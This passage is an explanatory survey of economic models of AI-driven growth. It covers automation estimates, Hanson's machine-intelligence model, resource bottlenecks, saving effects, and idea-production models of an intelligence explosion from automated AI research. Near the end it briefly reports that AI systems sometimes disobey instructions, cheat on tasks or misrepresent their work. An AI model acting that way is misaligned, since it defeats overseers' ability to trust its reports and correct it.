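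One possible explanation for steady growth is that two effects on capital's share of income roughly cancelled out for decades. Better machines reduce the share, while new automation raises it. Because the share stayed near one third, improvements in machines added a similar amount to growth each year.

The numbers are much less certain than the explanation. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls from 87% to 57% and the machine advantage falls to 2.2 points. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss is 134%, so TFP would have declined. Halving the automation rate has an even larger effect, cutting the machine advantage in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1. Almost all TFP growth would then be baseline growth, and there would be little reason to think automation was its main source.

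The result therefore depends on a language model's judgement of which tasks machines were doing in 1950. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Their estimates have already changed considerably. In January 2026, they put the machine advantage at 5 points or more, using a somewhat different definition. In February, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March draft and also assumes that inventors would have improved the machines of 1950 just as quickly even with no new tasks to automate, which seems unlikely.

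### Can partial automation predict full automation?

One interpretation of this history is that automation sustains growth without speeding it up. Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next invention to do so. Estimates for individual technologies fit this view. Steam and robots each added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, and electricity and computers added one point or somewhat more in their best years. Growth of 2% a year could be the sum of many such contributions, with new ones replacing those that fade.

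Robin Hanson and Keller Scholl also found no sign of a recent break in the pattern when they looked for changes in the amount and kind of automation across all American jobs. However, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, describes work they posted before 2020, so it does not cover later AI systems.

Steady growth does not prove that automation was needed to sustain it. Growth would have looked much the same if electricity, computers and robots had made little difference and other sources of growth had been steady. Jones and Tonetti try to separate these possibilities, but their calculation depends on the automation rate, which is uncertain.

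The other interpretation is that partial automation cannot show what full automation would do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering for human labour once people are no longer the weak links. Earlier machines did particular tasks, whereas AI systems can increasingly apply what they learn in one task to others. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) similarly objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. Jones partly agrees, since he expects growth to accelerate once machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

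The historical record is strong evidence that partial automation does not permanently raise the growth rate. If the language model's estimates are even roughly right, the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four-fifths without any lasting acceleration. But people still earned 58% of business income in 2023, so their labour remained a major limit on output. Because no economy has come close to removing that limit, the past 150 years cannot rule out a large acceleration if machines could do every task.

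If the share of tasks that people still do keeps falling at its past rate of 1.7% a year, it will halve about every 40 years, from 19% in 2023 to a little under 10% in the 2060s. To reach 1% by 2043, it would have to fall by about 15% a year, almost nine times as fast.

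## Models in which machines replace labour in production

Full automation has no historical precedent, so economists use growth models to study it. In the simplest models, automation does not speed up research, and any acceleration in growth comes from machines that produce more machines.

### Why adding machines normally stops working

Take an economy with fixed technology and a fixed number of workers, in which machines have an exponent of one third. People invest 24% of output in new machines, and 6% of existing machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at this rate:

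growth of machines = 0.24 × (output / machines) − 0.06

When the machines are worth two years of output, the stock of machines grows by 6% a year. Because of diminishing returns, output grows only a third as fast, so output per machine falls. The stock's growth slows to 2% a year when the machines are worth three years of output. At four years of output, replacing worn-out machines uses up all investment and growth stops. Saving more would only raise the level of output at which growth stops, which is a level effect.

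Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, start with the simplest case:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here A is the yearly output of one machine and B that of one worker. Because people can turn output into machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, output per machine falls towards A but never below it. Growth therefore settles at the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, and continues indefinitely without new technology. Labour's share of income, BL / (AK + BL), falls towards zero.

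Endless growth is not necessarily fast growth. With the same saving and depreciation as before, the long-run rate depends on how quickly machines can reproduce:

| Machines built per machine per year (A) | Long-run growth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 30% |

If A rises, the growth rate keeps rising too. When A rises by 2% a year, the growth rate before depreciation doubles about every 35 years. This path is less extreme than hyperbolic growth, because output never reaches infinity at a finite date.

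Machines can sustain growth even if they are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, which economists call gross substitution. In a standard version with an elasticity of 2 and equal weights on the two inputs, machines working without people would still produce a quarter of A each, and growth can continue as long as that covers depreciation. With an elasticity below one, a fixed supply of labour limits output however many machines there are.

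### Hanson's machine-intelligence model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put numbers on the transition. His production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is general technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. L is work that either people or sufficiently intelligent machines can do. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

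At first, a machine that could replace a worker is too expensive to build. Wages rise with output per person while computers get cheaper, until investing in a machine worker brings the same return as investing in ordinary computers. From then on, investors build as many machine workers as they can profitably employ.

Steady growth in both periods follows the same formula:

growth = (a + w × h + m × p) / (1 − β − m)

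Hanson sets the rate of improvement in general technology, a, at 1% and the growth rate of the human population, h, at 1.5%. He assumes that computer costs halve every two years, which makes their rate of decline, p, about 34.7%. The exponent on human work is w, and the exponent on everything that computers do is m. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers.

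Before machines replace workers, growth is (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards, labour's exponent is added to that of machines, so w falls from 0.25 to zero and m rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth becomes (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23, or 45% a year. The top of the fraction grows fivefold because falling computer costs now affect a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. The bottom halves because a larger share of the inputs can now be bought with extra output.

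Hanson also considers an economy in which people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. If those jobs have an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. The last two rows below apply his formula to slower falls in computer costs.

| Case | Growth (continuous rate) | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People do all the work in L | 4.3% | 16 years |
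| Machines do all of it | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a 5% share | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all of it, computer costs halve every five years | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Machines do all of it, computer costs stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

Almost all of the jump therefore depends on computer costs continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, replacing workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The formula also assumes that machine workers get cheaper as fast as computers do, which is doubtful for any job that involves physical work.

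Hanson calls his estimates conservative, mainly because technology in this model improves no faster when the economy grows faster. He also assumes strong diminishing returns. Raising all the exponents by a fifth, while keeping initial growth the same, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. But he also assumes that machines never wear out and that factories can build them instantly, which makes growth faster. The model also favours faster growth when some jobs can only be done by humans, because its Cobb-Douglas form lets abundant machines make up for scarce people. If the remaining human tasks were essential, they could hold growth back much more.

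In one variation, technology improves through learning by doing, as producers gain experience. General technology depends on all past output, and computer costs depend on how many computers people have built. Hanson chose the strength of these effects to reproduce the original 16-year doubling time. Reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without end. The result is too sensitive to use as a forecast, because it changes this much when machines take over 1% of production, but it shows how strongly faster growth could cause further acceleration. Hanson used the version without learning for his main estimates.

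In another version of the model, automation can happen gradually. Jobs are ranked by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over the jobs at the bottom of the ranking first. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one-quarter of the way up. Computers would then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in about four years if their costs halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

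### When robots become worth building

Falling computer costs are not the only route to full automation. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can buy either equipment for workers to use or robots that do workers' jobs. As equipment accumulates, workers become more productive and their wages rise, while the price of a robot stays the same. Robots become worthwhile once

equipment per worker > price of a robot × α / (1 − α)

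where α is the exponent on equipment. If α is one third, firms start building robots when each worker has equipment worth half the price of a robot.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. By this rule, a robot that could do everything a worker does, and that lasted as long as other equipment, would already be worth buying at any price below about $850,000. If capital per worker grew by 2% a year, that price limit would double in 35 years.

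Trammell and Korinek infer that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Mookherjee and Ray reach a similar conclusion because a person can own ever more machines but cannot copy their own labour. In their model, saving alone leads to gradual automation and drives labour's share of income towards zero, although wages may rise forever. Neither argument shows when this would happen, and both depend on wages or capital continuing to grow in the meantime.

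### Land, energy and materials

Even machines that can build copies of themselves need space and raw materials. To allow for this, Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land, with a 5% share of income:

Y = A × (machines and labour)^0.95 × land^0.05

A is again general technology. Once machines do nearly all the work, the stock of machines grows at the same rate as output in the long run. Output growth g then equals technology growth plus 0.95 × g, so g equals technology growth divided by 0.05.

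Suppose that technology improves by 1% a year. With capital's share at about 33%, as it is today, the economy would grow by 1 / 0.67, or 1.5%, a year. After full automation, with land's share at 5%, it would grow by 1 / 0.05, or 20%. That is more than 13 times faster, but growth would be constant rather than hyperbolic, because each new machine has slightly less land to work with. The rate is also below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If land's share were 10%, growth would be only 10%.

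Growth could take a long time to approach the 20% rate. Suppose that just after full automation the stock of machines grows by 5% a year, after subtracting the 5% lost to wear. With a constant saving rate and 1% technological progress, the stock's growth rate would take about 65 years to reach 10% a year. If robots were cheap enough, growth would start much higher.

Natural resources could also be harder to replace than this equation allows. If a resource is a complement to machines, its owners' share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and the supply of the resource limits output. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and their share is not rising noticeably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are present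 at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could extract more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu also think there is room to grow. They estimate that energy use could expand about a thousandfold and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. But if resource use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would fill all habitable land in about 16 years and reach the energy limit about a decade later. So these limits would not prevent explosive growth from starting, but they would end it.

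An input's low share of income today is weaker evidence than it seems that the input will not limit growth, because the share of a complement rises as it becomes scarce. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is much harder to replace over short periods than over long ones. Fast growth would give firms little time to adapt, so this short-run difficulty may matter more than it has in the past.

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth sped up roughly 30-fold from the farming era before it hit a bottleneck, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From that single case they calculated a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold again. They then lowered the estimate because measured returns to scale seem to be well above the level their growth model needs for explosive growth, and because a rapid build-up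 of AI workers could produce explosive growth for some time even if a bottleneck existed.

### How fast machines can multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth with no technological progress at all. In their model, people divide their investment between AI workers and other capital. If labour's exponent is 0.7 and machines wear out slowly, output grows by more than 30% a year when

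cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

One estimate of the cost of an AI worker is based on the computing power of the human brain. A common best guess is 10^15 operations a second, which would have cost about $15,000 in hardware and electricity at 2023 prices. The required saving rate is then 20%, which is normal for a Western country. If AI workers wore out at 30% a year, the required rate would be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have achieved.

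The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If AI needs ten times the estimate, each AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices, but reply that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. AI software might also become more efficient than the brain. In Hanson's formula, hardware prices falling at that rate would give growth of 37% a year.

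The $15,000 figure excludes the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%, and the same model would give growth of only about 7% a year before depreciation at a saving rate of 20%. That assumption is pessimistic, since many jobs need no body and a robot can work day and night. Mass production would probably also lower the price. Still, the calculation suggests that cheap robots matter as much as cheap computing.

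Factories, power stations and mines also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model, but delays would matter if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. The best precedent is China, where output grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in the best years. Explosive growth would require sustaining twice that peak rate for years. No country has come close to this, but machines that help to build factories could make it possible.

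### If consumer goods still need people

Machines might become good at making other machines while people were still needed for haircuts, meals or childcare. Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines would then grow as fast as machines could build more machines, but consumption could grow at a different rate, depending on how far machines could replace people in making consumer goods.

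In the Cobb-Douglas case, consumption grows at the growth rate of machines multiplied by capital's exponent. If machines grow by 30% a year and the exponent is one third, consumption grows by 10% a year and workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. If machines and workers are complements in producing consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Trammell and Korinek set the Cobb-Douglas case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. They expect machines capable of driving rapid growth to be good substitutes for people in general.

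Another objection is that copying existing workers may not make people much richer. Doubling the human population can double output without raising output per person. If the new workers are machines, the extra output goes to the same number of people, who may not want twice as much of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output many times over and require no new inventions. They agree that explosive growth would be much harder if AI did not also speed up research.

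### When automation reduces saving

All of these models depend on people continuing to invest. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes how automation could undermine that investment. In its model, people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and invest half of their wages in machines and in their own skills. When old, they live on the income from both and save nothing. Machines replace unskilled workers but make skilled workers more productive.

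In their example, each machine can at first do the work of one young worker. Then machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | When machines improve | One period later | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Wage of a young worker | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

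Output almost triples at first, because the old still own the machines and skills they paid for when wages were higher. But the wages of the young fall by half, so they save half as much. The next generation therefore has fewer machines and skills, which lowers output and wages further. Output settles 25% above its starting level, so the improvement does not raise the long-run growth rate. The first generation gains, but every later generation is worse off than before the improvement.

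Total output can even end up below where it started. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which programmers write code that lasts longer and longer. As old code accumulates, firms need fewer new programmers, so wages and saving fall. When young people save 20% of their wages, national income first rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. At a saving rate of 85%, the same improvement in code leaves people permanently better off.

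Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that small advances in robots can do harm while large ones help, and that harm is more likely when people save little. If robots are productive enough, rising output and saving reinforce each other and growth continues indefinitely, as it does when Y = AK + BL.

The stagnation results depend on who saves. In the model where Y = AK + BL, people reinvest part of all income, including income from machines. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, people save only out of wages, which automation reduces. In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, better robots can lower output after a generation, but the effect nearly disappears if a single household that lives forever does all the saving, because it invests more when machines are scarce and returns are high.

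Real saving behaviour gives little support to models that predict stagnation. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of it than wage earners do, so automation could raise saving. They also show that if the return on machines keeps rising, saving cannot normally fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Retirees could still spend much of the gain if they owned most of the machines.

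Governments could also intervene. Sachs and Kotlikoff consider a one-time tax that takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps. The government uses part of the income from those machines to maintain them and pays the rest to the young, who can then save more. Every generation ends up better off than if the machines had not improved. Imas adds that each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments plenty of time to adopt such a policy.

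Imas also examines the opposite worry, that automation would lead to too much saving and too little spending. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the owners of capital spend 20 cents. When labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, output drops by almost half, because income shifts to owners who already have most of what they want. This version assumes that the unspent money never becomes investment. When Imas adds investment, output collapses only if interest rates cannot fall far enough for the extra savings to be invested. He considers shrinking output unlikely, since people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably redistribute income first, but he thinks weak demand could slow growth.

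## Models in which machines do the research

In the models above, technology mostly improves at a rate fixed in advance, however many machines the economy has. If machines did the research, having more of them would improve technology faster, and better technology would in turn supply more machine researchers. Whether this loop would speed up or fade depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

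### How hard it is to find new ideas

An idea production function gives the pace of discovery for a given number of researchers and a given level of technology. Charles Jones proposed the usual version in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it gains per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. β measures diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. When technology is twice as good, the same number of researchers achieves half the growth rate if β is 1 and an eighth if β is 3.

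*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates β by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of the research effort behind it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. From 1971 to 2014 that number grew by about 35% a year, but by 2014 chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up the pace. Output per researcher therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

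Across the American economy, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen. Growth per researcher has dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, which gives a β of 3.1. This estimate is less reliable than the one for chips, because TFP depends on many things besides research and many inventions never appear in a research budget.

The annual declines are similar, but chips improved far more during that time. Each time chip density doubles, it takes only about 15% more research effort to keep it growing at the same rate, whereas each doubling of economy-wide TFP requires more than eight times the effort.

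### Why growth needs more and more researchers

For technology to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β:

growth of technology = λ × growth in the number of researchers / β

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 3.1. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, roughly the American average since the 1930s, technology can grow by 1.4% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, discoveries continue, but technology's growth rate halves within 23 years and halves again over the next 46. This theory is called semi-endogenous growth. A country can raise the share of its workers who do research for a while, but in the long run the number of researchers depends on the size of the population.

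*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) models what happens when population falls. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, total future research is finite, and so is the improvement in technology. In the example above, a decline of 1% a year would leave technology at most 72% above its starting level. Living standards level off while the population gradually disappears, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". He expects this stagnation if birth rates stay below replacement level, unless something other than people can do the research.

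### Letting machines supply the effort

Ord shows what changes when AI systems replace the researchers. Let C be the computing power available for research and A the efficiency of AI software. The number of machine researchers is then C × A, since software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the equation behind von Foerster's and Roodman's curves, with B equal to λ − β. Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when total research to date doubles. Without any new chips, software progress speeds up if r is above one, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly one, and slows down if r is below one, even though machines do all the work.

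If λ is 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply returns of 5 for chips but only 0.3 for the whole economy. Machine researchers could not sustain an acceleration by themselves if they had to improve everything at once, but they might if they worked on the technology behind AI.

### Three kinds of research that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these cases in one model. Software research makes AI systems more efficient, hardware research makes chips more powerful, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy. Progress in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research.

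To see how the loops combine, suppose that the supply of machine labour rises by 1%. Let f be the fraction of tasks in an activity that machines do, so that 1% more machine labour raises the effort in that activity by f%. With subscripts S, H and A for the three kinds of research and Y for ordinary production, the effects are:

- Software ends up fS/βS % better. Effort rises by fS %, and dividing by βS allows for diminishing returns.
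- Hardware ends up fH/βH % better for the same reason.
- Output rises by fY % because machines also produce goods and services.
- General technology ends up fA/βA % better. That raises output by fA/((1−α)βA) %, where α is capital's share of income and 1−α is the labour share. The division by 1−α is there because people invest part of the extra output in ordinary equipment, which raises output again.

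Better software, better chips and the extra chips that higher output pays for all add to machine labour. If they add more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

With βS at 1, βH at 0.2, βA at 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the terms have very different weights.

| Activity | Size of the term at full automation | Automation needed if machines do nothing else |
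| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary production | 1 | Breaks even at 100% |
| Software research | 1 | Breaks even at 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.54 | Not enough even at 100% |

If machines did the same fraction of the work in all four activities, the threshold would be 13%, because the four terms add up to about 7.5. If machines worked only on software and hardware research, the threshold would be 17%.

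These thresholds are low mainly because of hardware. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%, and automating hardware research alone would only break even. The value of 0.2 comes from four decades of Moore's law, and chips may not keep improving so easily.

In the condition, f is the percentage by which effort rises when machine labour rises by 1%. It equals the fraction of tasks that machines do only if plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work elsewhere. Engineers have used software to help design chips for decades, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in American business in 2023. If f were that high, growth should have exploded long ago. If tasks are complements, f can be much smaller than the fraction of tasks that machines do, although Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks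 of this kind do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite values.

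With the values above, the terms in the condition add up to 1.33, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Software research contributes 1, hardware contributes 0.25, and production and general research together add about 0.08. Growth would therefore not accelerate without the small amount of automation outside software, and hardware accounts for three-quarters of the excess over 1.

That is a weakness over such a short period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, while companies can use better software almost immediately. If hardware research contributed nothing in the first six years, the total would be 1.08, and growth would accelerate much more slowly.

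With 5% automation elsewhere, the total also stays above one if the returns to software research are lower than assumed, as long as they are above about 0.67.

### Uncertain returns to software research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of these returns and adds a new one, based mainly on how fast the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen.

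| Basis of the estimate | Returns to software research | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the central estimates are above 0.67, but most of the ranges extend well below it. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, growth would accelerate only once machines did all software research and more than 8% of the work in the other sectors.

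Tadepalli's figure compares two trends. The computing power AI systems need for a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. But estimates of how fast computing needs have fallen differ by a factor of ten between sources.

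Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, see the evidence as favourable overall. They take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from an earlier analysis of three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, provided that machines did all the research and nothing else slowed progress.

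But a λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas Jones's theory assumes λ is at most 1. The speed of the acceleration depends on both the difference λ − β and the ratio of the two. With λ at 0.7 and the same ratio, reaching a tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years. Chan and colleagues also warn that past estimates may be too high because computing power was growing rapidly at the same time, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have needed more chips.

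### Each generation takes time

Ord's separate objection is that, in equations of this kind, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. A real AI system must be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Progress can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, because infinitely many generations must fit into a finite period.

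Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. But on their path, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Developers could improve an existing model between training runs, or get several doublings from one run, but it is unclear how far either approach could go.

Growth can still accelerate when the generation time is fixed. Ord shows that a growth rate can keep rising forever without reaching a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, the level of technology, A, grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord's argument is therefore better evidence against a singularity than against a large increase in growth.

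### Experiments need computing power

Machine researchers also need chips to test their ideas. According to figures gathered in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company had a million machine researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

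Chan and colleagues conclude that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, meaning years of AI progress in months or less, if researchers can only learn what works for the largest models by running experiments that are a fixed fraction of their size. Software that is twice as efficient halves the computing power needed for a given experiment, but it also lets a company train a model that is effectively twice as large. The experiments then have to double in size too, so the company can run no more of them than before.

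How well researchers and computing power can replace each other is an open question. Researchers have predicted the behaviour of large models from very small ones, which suggests that small experiments, which need little computing power, can be informative. But some improvements matter much more for large models than for small ones. Estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

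In the full model by Davidson and colleagues, a shortage of computing power for experiments can ease, because higher output pays for more chips. But investing in and building that extra capacity takes time. The shortage would therefore be more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one.

### Greater efficiency may not mean greater ability

In the equations above, better software means more machine researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. This simplification is conservative in one respect, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it assumes that numbers can make up for missing ability. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

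Tadepalli's own model therefore requires efficiency to improve fast enough to expand the machine workforce, and capability to improve fast enough for machines to take over the remaining human tasks. Neither can substitute for the other. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks hold up the work, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of machine researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

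Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the progress that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, far above the required value of one. Efficiency returns, at 1.07, are barely above one.

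Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so better data on the rate of efficiency progress would be more useful than refining the theory.

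These calculations leave out another possible gap, between efficiency and the quality of the best model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, capabilities would eventually stop improving even if machine researchers kept finding better algorithms. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI systems could rapidly improve at research that computers can check, while progress in other work stayed at its old pace. Software research would then accelerate without raising fY or fA much.

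### How much research machines already do

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This ratio does not measure how much of the research the agents did. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

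OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

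The 46% is not an estimate of fS, because it leaves out the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, which are probably the ones agents do worst. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a closer measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If fS were 0.26, the condition set by Davidson and colleagues would still be missed by 0.74. To make up the difference, machines would have to do about 11% of the work in each of the other sectors, or 15% of hardware research alone.

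Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better way to measure f. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers equals the percentage by which research effort rises when it runs 1% more of them. No company publishes that share. According to OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If, for illustration, a researcher costs $4,000 a day and experiments cost twice as much as researchers, AI's share would be 17%. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, which would reduce the figure, but its most active researchers use far more AI than the median.

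Measures of progress are harder to connect to f, because capabilities have sped up before without much help from machine researchers. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers were then using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. One of the four measures Epoch AI analyzed showed no acceleration.

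The remaining weaknesses of AI systems are more direct evidence that fS is below one. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations these systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But the systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people have to step in when a system cannot complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. These failures do not give a value for f, but they show that software research has not yet reached the full automation in the six-year simulation.

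Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI model raises research productivity, which avoids having to estimate f. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, without more people or chips, if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive. That is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity over the same 16 points.

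The gain per point is probably increasing, since recent models have changed researchers' work much more than early ones did. The gain from the latest models could therefore be higher than the average over 16 points. The 15% threshold also applies only if the return to research is exactly one. If the true return were 1.7, a gain of 9% a point would be enough.

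## Limits on acceleration: unautomated tasks, slow adoption and regulation

If machines did most research and production but people still had to do the rest, the human part could hold back everything else. Economists who expect AI to have a modest effect on growth mostly rely on this argument. Others point to limits outside the technology, such as licensing laws, cautious organisations and customers who prefer a human.

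### Baumol's cost disease

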